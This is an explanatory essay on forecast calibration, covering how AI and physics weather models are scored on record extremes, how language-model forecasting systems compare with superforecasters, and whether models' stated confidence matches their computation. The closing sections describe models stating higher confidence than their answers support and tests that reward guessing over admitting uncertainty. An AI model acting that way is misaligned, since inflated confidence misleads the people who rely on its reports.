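A hypothetical 100-day summer with four days of record heat shows the problem with such a score. An alarmist forecasts a 100% chance of a record every day. A careful forecaster gives ten risky days a 40% chance each and the rest zero. All four records fall on those ten days, so the careful forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

If we score only the four record days, the alarmist gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the careful forecaster gets 0.36. Over all 100 days, the alarmist scores 0.96 and the careful forecaster scores 0.024. Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred rewards whoever always predicts one. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster graded this way has to choose between a good grade and an honest forecast.

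Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks to address this problem. One counted false alarms as well as missed records, and the other used only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES performed better in both.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, took the question further, with the lead author of the original study on the team. They compared HRES with three deterministic AI models in 2022, using the same records and the same reference data for all four. The fourth model here, Aurora, comes from Microsoft. These are their results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

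| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

HRES correctly forecast more of the heat records, but it also forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. It forecast roughly the right number of cold and wind records, though often in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

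The ranking therefore depends on how heavily each kind of mistake counts. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the record days, HRES generally came first, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Biegert's team then used a score that includes every case but gives weight only to values beyond the record. Under that score, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

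The second score is also uneven, because it penalizes wrongly forecasting a record more than missing one by the same margin. With a record of 40 °C, forecasting 39 when 41 occurs gets a penalty of 1, but forecasting 41 when 39 occurs gets a penalty of 3. The score is also a variant of squared error, so it suits models trained on squared error. When the researchers separated the information in the forecasts from their miscalibration, they found that all the models had roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that most of the difference was in calibration.

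The group's earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), applied the same statistical recalibration to every model before scoring it. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. Because the recalibration used the same outcomes as the scoring, these results show what the models could achieve with ideal correction, not what a user would have received.

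Someone deciding whether to protect against heat can use the table above to compare the costs of following each forecast. For every 100 records, a user who follows HRES pays for protection 152 times and suffers 47 unprotected losses, while a user who follows Aurora pays 38 times and suffers 73. The extra 114 rounds of protection prevent about 26 losses, so HRES is the better guide if protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents, and Aurora is better if it costs more. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind extremes in which HRES was likewise worth more where protection was cheap, and ECMWF's single-forecast AI model was worth more where it was expensive.

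### Comparing whole ensembles

With a reliable ensemble, users don't have to choose between these two models, because each user can decide how probable an event must be before they act. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the ensemble forecasts of GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based system. They checked forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, against ECMWF's *analysis*, its best estimate of the weather when a new forecast starts.

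They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, since weather services rarely issue the raw output. The correction used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread at each place.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
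| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The raw physics ensemble was too narrow. At short range, its spread was only about 65 to 70% of its typical error, and outcomes fell above all of its members far more often than below all of them. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as it forecast, but about as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast.

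After statistical correction, the physics ensemble matched the AI models on missed records, meaning the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member. This measure counts only days when a record occurred, so it is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, and any ensemble can improve its score by widening its range. The corrected ensemble seems to have done this, because it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. On the Brier score, which covers every day, the correction closed only part of the gap with the AI models.

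During the heatwave of July 2022, London's temperature on 19 July was higher than every member of the physics ensemble had predicted in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI ensembles' forecasts were too hot at first but corrected this as the day approached, while the physics ensemble's forecasts were too cool throughout.

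### Which records count

All of these results depend on an estimate of what the weather was. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Some of the others nearly matched, falling on similar days or in neighboring cells. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles' advantage was much smaller, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records forecast three days ahead.

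Each AI model did best against the kind of data it had been tuned to. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the analysis. A model's good score can therefore come partly from learning the quirks of one reconstruction.

Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both reconstructions also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, which supports Wessel and colleagues' main claim. But 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble. So when a record fell, someone who had treated an AI ensemble's hottest member as the worst case would have been wrong about half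 the time.

Zhang and colleagues' temperature results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against the analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on record days against either reference.

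### Bigger margins, wind and storms

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble at increasing distances beyond the old record, measured in standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that place and month. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble's score by 18 to 34% for heat beyond the old record, and by 55 to 62% for heat two standard deviations above it.

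Very little of the AI models' apparent success at extrapolation comes from extreme heat that occurred. Of the 5,129 heat records in van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, only 28 were more than two standard deviations beyond the old limit, and some of those may belong to the same event. The physics ensemble gave such heat about eight times the probability justified by its frequency, so much of the AI models' advantage came from forecasting it less often when it did not occur. The researchers also took their thresholds from ERA5, whose climate differs from the physics model's, and they note that this mismatch may account for part of the AI models' advantage.

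Even when forecasts were scored at the level of the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was set. On days when a heat record fell, its forecasts scored about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are valuable to anyone who pays for protection, but they don't show that the model gives better warnings of the heat that does occur.

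In two-day forecasts of cold, the AI ensembles also beat the physics ensemble on the most extreme cases that occurred. Their results for wind were mixed. Three of the four beat the physics ensemble for winds at the old record, but in ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond it, WeatherNext 2 and one other did worse. A small public version of GenCast did worse for wind at every distance from the old record and every lead time.

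AI models also predict where tropical cyclones will go better than how strong they will be. In Chalumeau and colleagues' test on storms from 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than the physics ensemble to the places where the storm went for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of both AI models' forecasts was also miscalibrated. An emergency manager using WeatherNext 2 would usually get a better forecast of where the storm was heading, but one that tended to understate its winds.

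Part of this weakness comes from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. But GenCast and WeatherNext 2 still had the bias after further training on ECMWF's analysis, which has stronger winds.

An AI model trained on global data may have learned from events similar to a local record that happened elsewhere. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The researchers who studied the rainfall attribute this to similar storms in other regions. In a related experiment, they trained another AI model, FourCastNet, on data without any strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted Category 5 storms poorly. A model may therefore forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region but fail on one that is unprecedented worldwide, and a count of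 local records doesn't separate the two kinds.

The favorable results for AI ensembles on record-breaking events come from preprints, which Messori and colleagues left out of their formal review of 73 peer-reviewed studies. They conclude that physics-based models still predict records, and the strength of very intense events, better than AI models do, but nearly all the record tests they reviewed used deterministic AI models. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World.

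Wessel and colleagues' evidence covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics ensemble. Good calibration for land temperature may not extend to other quantities, since the ranges that Asch and colleagues tested were mostly too narrow. None of these studies checked whether an AI ensemble's spread widens reliably when the atmosphere enters a state unlike anything in the model's training data. Users would need that signal to know that the model's track record no longer applied.

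Forecasters can combine AI and physics models. The review describes a Chinese system that steers a physics model towards the large-scale weather pattern forecast by FuXi. The system kept the physics model's skill at forecasting rainfall and cyclone intensity and gained FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecasts as boundary data for a regional physics model. This gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the boundary data came from a global physics model.

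## How well do language models put probabilities on future events?

A weather model makes the same kind of forecast every day, and forecasters soon learn whether it was right, which gives them a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Language models are given questions that have no such record. Questions in a contest that ended in September 2026 included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. An AI system has to answer such questions roughly as a human analyst does, by reading the news, looking for comparable cases and settling on a probability.

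The best systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as accurately as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that their probabilities are calibrated, and almost none for the questions that matter most to planners, such as what a new policy would do or what conditions will be like in thirty years.

### How an AI forecaster works

The core of the system is usually a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the rest as a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to delegate work to a subordinate AI agent.

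The Forecasting Research Institute describes one leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. For the data-centre question, the sub-questions might be which legislatures have bills pending, when their sessions end and how often similar bills pass. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

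Some systems combine their agents' estimates by taking the median and then pushing it away from 50%. The idea is that each agent sees only part of the evidence and gives a cautious estimate, so the median is too close to 50%. Wang (2026) rebuilt a design of this kind in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, using five agents that work from different evidence. The last step multiplies the log odds of the median by 1.15, which turns 80% into 83%. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, makes the forecast worse if the agents are already overconfident.

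Developers can refine a forecasting system by testing it on past events. According to the Hindustan Times, they give it snapshots of old data, have it forecast events that have since happened, then change its instructions and run the same questions again. But the underlying model may have learned the outcomes during training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forget what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance. Tests on events that have not happened yet avoid this problem.

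A language model adds little if it has only the question to work from. Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without search or background information. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models, all since replaced by Anthropic, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, the overall frequency of "yes", would have scored about 0.216. Even this small advantage may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because the training data of three of the four ran past June 2025.

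Web search improves forecasts, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before they were played, and web access improved the Brier score by only 0.023. Football results depend heavily on luck, which limits how much any research can help. In the spring 2026 bot tournament of its FutureEval benchmark, Metaculus (2026) entered eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups, and the differences between their scores could have been noise. Yet after surveying 39 developers from the previous tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference now that everyone uses frontier models. The two findings can both be true, since scaffolding includes much more than search.

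More elaborate reasoning can also make a forecast worse. On 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025, Wang's five-agent design had an average Brier score of 0.205. A simple method that looked up how often a statistic had risen over similar periods in the past scored a better 0.184. Wang used fixed formulas in place of live language models, so the result is a reason for caution about the design but doesn't measure what current models can do.

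### Level with the best humans, over a few months

Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times, they distinguished events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses its benchmark, ForecastBench, to compare AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic series and counts of conflict events. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

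In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

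The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, because the margins of error overlap so much. Failing to find a difference does not prove that AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute warned that the ranking could change as more questions resolve. It had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

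Metaculus has a more direct comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the best bots against the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals (0 = level) | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
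| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The professionals may still have a modest lead, or the bots may have one, but a gap as wide as the one in early 2025 is unlikely. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, a stronger result than the team comparison suggests.

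On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner. He told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the seasonal comparison because its human entrants may not be the best available. It also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favors a bot that can update its forecasts around the clock. A forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future and works with the AI company Preseen called such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

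Some developers point to trading profits instead. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but the top of such a list will include traders who were lucky as well as skilled. Profit is also poor evidence of calibration, since a trader can make money by being less wrong than the other side.

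### An old baseline and a visible price

*Not So Fast*, by the company Good Judgment, disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its points can be checked. The superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in July 2024, working mostly alone and updating little. Good Judgment cites trials in which teams did better than individuals.

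Metaculus's results weaken this objection, because its professionals forecast live and barely led the bots in spring 2026. Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as reporting that the professionals had won every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of most of 2024 and 2025, before their lead shrank.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One of the institute's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A sports database helps a lot in answering that, whereas the company's clients bring it unfamiliar problems with little data.

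The most serious objection is that a system could get a respectable score on ForecastBench's market questions without forecasting, by copying the market's probability. The questions include that probability as of ten days before forecasts were due. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

A pseudonymous analyst worked out how much copying is worth. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 resolved market forecasts and published the method, so others can recompute the figures. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's to allow for the difficulty of the questions. It then adds back a constant and converts the result *B* into an index, (1 − √*B*) × 100, on which higher is better. These were the values for market questions in August 2026:

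| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| The institute's basic model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same kind of runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| A forecaster who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Including the price raised the basic runs' scores by about 16 points, but they still scored below someone who copied it, because their changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average. These runs lack the research tools that Cassi's system has, so they do not show how well a full system could do without a price.

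Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they had been shown, but the formula uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older price). Measured against the price in the prompt, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than if they had copied it.

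With 527 tests, a few entries would appear to beat the market by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results do not need the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The evidence that they add information to the market price is therefore suggestive, and for the superforecasters it rests on only 57 questions.

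Two good forecasters working separately would tend to agree, so a high correlation with market prices does not establish copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on such decisions and cites September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but if the market was at 92%, their forecast improved on its Brier score by only 0.0064.

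An AI forecaster is most useful on questions that have no market price, since anyone can read the price for free where a busy market exists. ForecastBench's market questions are a poor guide to how well it does on those questions. About half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

### Accuracy is not calibration

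All these comparisons rank forecasters on overall accuracy, which combines calibration with discrimination. A company that acts on a 5% risk needs to know whether events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time, and matching superforecasters' overall accuracy doesn't establish that.

Wang's experiment shows how far accuracy and calibration can diverge. On 1,077 questions from October 2025, the version with the best Brier score (0.185) had an average calibration error of 6.5 percentage points, while another version with a slightly worse score (0.188) had an error of only 2.3 points. When Wang selected the best method for each question in hindsight, the Brier score improved to 0.120 but the calibration error rose to 24 points. Selecting this way favors higher probabilities for events that happened and lower ones for events that did not, so the chosen forecasts look severely underconfident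 as a group.

Older models were clearly biased toward "yes". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet, without search. On average, their probabilities of "yes" were 7 to 14 percentage points too high. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community (lower is better). These results are mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models and the study used a single prompt rather than a full forecasting system. In August 2026, however, *Telling the Future* still listed overconfidence among the flaws of current forecasting agents, along with occasional mistakes in applying probability.

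A model with a good average score can also forecast poorly in particular subjects. On 34 geopolitical questions in Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored worse, at 0.229, although their overall scores were close. With so few questions, some of this difference is luck. But the models' best and worst subjects differed, so a user can't assume that a newer version has kept its predecessor's strengths. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models also did worse on heavily traded events, which more people care about, than on obscure ones.

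Most of this evidence concerns yes-or-no questions. A planner often needs a range instead, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the oil price in six months. A model can be well calibrated on whether a price will rise and still give ranges that are much too narrow, because the yes-or-no question depends on the middle of the distribution and the range depends on its edges. Only a test of coverage, which measures how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges, would reveal this. The institute planned to add range questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with new superforecaster predictions. Until it has results from both, a high place on its leaderboard is no evidence about ranges, and the human forecasts used for comparison still date from 2024.

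### When several models agree

Adding forecasts from two more models can improve on a single model's forecast, but shared errors limit the gain, as they do in weather ensembles. If three forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of a single forecaster. Averaging therefore removes two thirds of the variance when errors are independent. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three older models, and at that level averaging removes only about 15% of the variance.

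Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise" and notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But the correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors overstates how much they share faults. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction. In the rainy town, the constant and the careful forecaster are both perfectly calibrated and unbiased, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The human figures may also come from tasks where errors behave differently. All three models leaned towards "yes", which is better evidence of a shared fault.

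Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.62 on those that resolved after June 2025. Most of the rise came from the four Claude models, which tended to give the same hedged forecasts. Those four share a developer, so the result is less informative about mixing models from different companies.

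Adding more AI forecasters does not reliably help. In the summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against them. Weak entries lowered the team's score, and their errors did not cancel out.

People who consult AI systems could spread these errors further. Spiro looked for this in Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no clear influence from the models. The study was probably too small to detect a modest effect. Human errors from before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors by topic, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics. If that pattern holds up, the models may have learned the bias from people, and a human second opinion would correct less of it than hoped.

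*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, from the academic project Bright Line Watch, lists probabilities and explanations on political questions from three current commercial AI systems: Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. It also includes forecasts from the Metaculus community and, for some events, experts. As the questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether the three systems forecast the same ones badly.

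### Questions about what a policy would do

Customers are already buying these forecasts for planning. The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, and that Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. But *Telling the Future* points out that it is hard to know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own. People choosing between options need to know how each option would change the odds.

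A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as the chance of a recession if a tariff passes. AI companies offer such forecasts as a feature. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The researchers were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

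It also takes a long time to build a track record for conditional forecasts. If a tariff does not pass, nobody can score a forecast that assumed it would. Someone who asks for forecasts about five rival policies and adopts one can score only the forecast for that policy.

Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the government closes schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. In severe outbreaks, hospitals overflow 60% of the time with closures and 70% without. In mild outbreaks, they overflow 10% of the time with closures and 20% without. Closing schools therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both cases. But a calibrated forecast based only on whether schools close would put the risk of overflow at 50% with closures and 30% without, because the government closes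 schools mostly in severe outbreaks.

But governments mostly close schools in severe outbreaks, so hospitals overflow in 50% of outbreaks with closures and only 30% of those without. Both percentages are correct answers to the conditional question, but together they make it look as though closing schools fills hospitals. The policymaker wanted to know what would happen in this outbreak with and without closures, which is a *causal* question.

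One remedy is to forecast severe and mild outbreaks separately, which recovers the 10-point benefit. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting them all is impractical for a human team but feasible for an AI system, though more expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right factors. If the system leaves out severity, the other nine may not be enough to remove the illusion.

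Researchers at the institute hope to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game based on *Civilization*. Unlike real events, a saved game can be replayed many times with one decision changed, which reveals both the effect of the decision and the full spread of outcomes. The experiment could show whether AI systems become less accurate as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, but applying the size of that loss to economic policy would require further argument.

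### Decades ahead, and the future of AI itself

Forecasting competitions have tested AI systems over short periods. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months, and the spring 2026 bot tournament that Metaculus analyzed had 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

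People ask for longer forecasts anyway. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream with a Metaculus director in which they asked its Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool accepts such a question just as it accepts one about next month, but a record of four-month questions doesn't show how much less reliable its answer becomes over 74 years.

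Researchers could avoid waiting for outcomes by training a model only on old text and asking it to forecast events that have since happened. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment. The training text would have to be free of later knowledge, and even then the result might not apply to models trained on newer text. The blog also mentions a study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but those forecasts came from humans.

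According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Calling this forecast a miss, as the blog does, assumes that the claimed solution is correct.

Some experts see nothing wrong with the method, because a few 5% events are bound to happen and AI milestones tend to arrive together. Suppose forecasters give 20 milestones a 5% chance each. If the milestones are independent, five or more will occur only about once in 400 tries. If they all depend on whether AI advances faster than expected, all 20 will occur together 5% of the time. A long list of misses could then result from one unlikely event, so forecasters should not overcorrect.

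Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly for the present. That works badly when progress keeps accelerating, and extrapolating the trend may work better. Alexander notes that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, a prediction that now looks close to right.

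Telling the system to assume fast progress does not fix the problem. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model given this instruction raises all its AI-related probabilities without working out what fast progress would imply for each question. AI policy planners therefore have to decide for themselves how far to adjust the forecasts. Little adjustment is needed if the past misses came from a single piece of bad luck, but if base rates are the wrong starting point for this subject, the next forecast will probably be too low as well. A few more years of outcomes may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

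## Do language models state the confidence their record supports?

The developers of a weather ensemble can check whether the published probability matches the one its runs supported. A language model writes "I'm 70% sure" the same way it writes any other sentence, so the number need not match the rest of its computation or its past accuracy. Researchers test whether it matches mostly on questions with known answers, which they can score without waiting for events to happen.

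### Three places to look for confidence

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as its confidence in each option. In a variant called P(True), the model is given a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of the token "true" is used as its confidence in that answer.

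Token probabilities are harder to use when an answer can take many forms, since "30 September" and "September 30th" split the probability of a single date. Researchers can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the right date is in autumn. Each answer looked like a plain fact, and the guessing showed only when the question was repeated.

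Users normally see neither of these. They see the model's *stated confidence*, a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certainly".

Any of the three can mislead. Repeated answers can agree because the model makes the same mistake each time. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, for example, DeepSeek-V3 always answered two or three. Token probabilities become inflated when a model writes out its reasoning first, because it has already committed to an answer before stating it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found an average gap of 36 percentage points between the token probabilities of such answers and their accuracy. On the main test, those probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure they tried.

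Suppose a model gives the same date in four tries out of ten and scattered dates in the rest, and adds "90% sure" every time. If its most common answer to such questions is right 40% of the time, the agreement among its answers was a good guide to its accuracy, and the stated 90% hid that. This is dishonest in the sense defined in the opening section, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead. If a model instead gives the same wrong date ten times and adds "90% sure", its stated confidence matches its computation, but the computation is wrong. Better reporting could correct the first model's stated confidence, while correcting the second model's date would take better knowledge.

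### What post-training changed

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the token probabilities of three models, including GPT-2, were well calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions worked fairly well but were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

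In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not after.

Developers build these systems in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the result is a *base model*. The training penalty is the logarithmic score, which is proper. Kalai and colleagues argue that this should produce calibration, because if raising or lowering all the model's higher probabilities by a common factor would reduce the penalty, training has not reached its minimum. In *post-training*, developers use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into an assistant, and those rewards need not be proper scores.

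A calibrated base model still produces falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over all 365 dates. But it then writes only one date, which is almost certainly wrong, and the reader can't see how uncertain the model was. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

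*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models from 2024 and 2025, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the calibration error of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

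They also asked the models directly how confident they were in each of the four options. These are the average gaps between confidence and accuracy for two of the larger models, in percentage points:

| Source of the confidence | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained chat | Qwen3 30B, base | Qwen3 30B, post-trained chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the options | 6 | 11 | 4 | 14 |
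| P(True) | 3 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Stated percentage | 17 | 41 | 40 | 68 |
| Stated in words | 27 | 45 | 36 | 57 |

Only one option in four is correct, so a model that claimed 100% confidence in every option would have a gap of 75 points. The post-trained Qwen3 came close to that gap when asked for a percentage, although its token probabilities were off by only 14 points. The base models' stated percentages were already poor, so post-training made an existing problem worse. The results for confidence stated in words also depend on how the researchers chose to convert words to percentages, with "very high" counted as 100% and "high" as 83%.

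### Why a model that guesses gets better marks

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, attribute part of the problem to the tests that developers compete on. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

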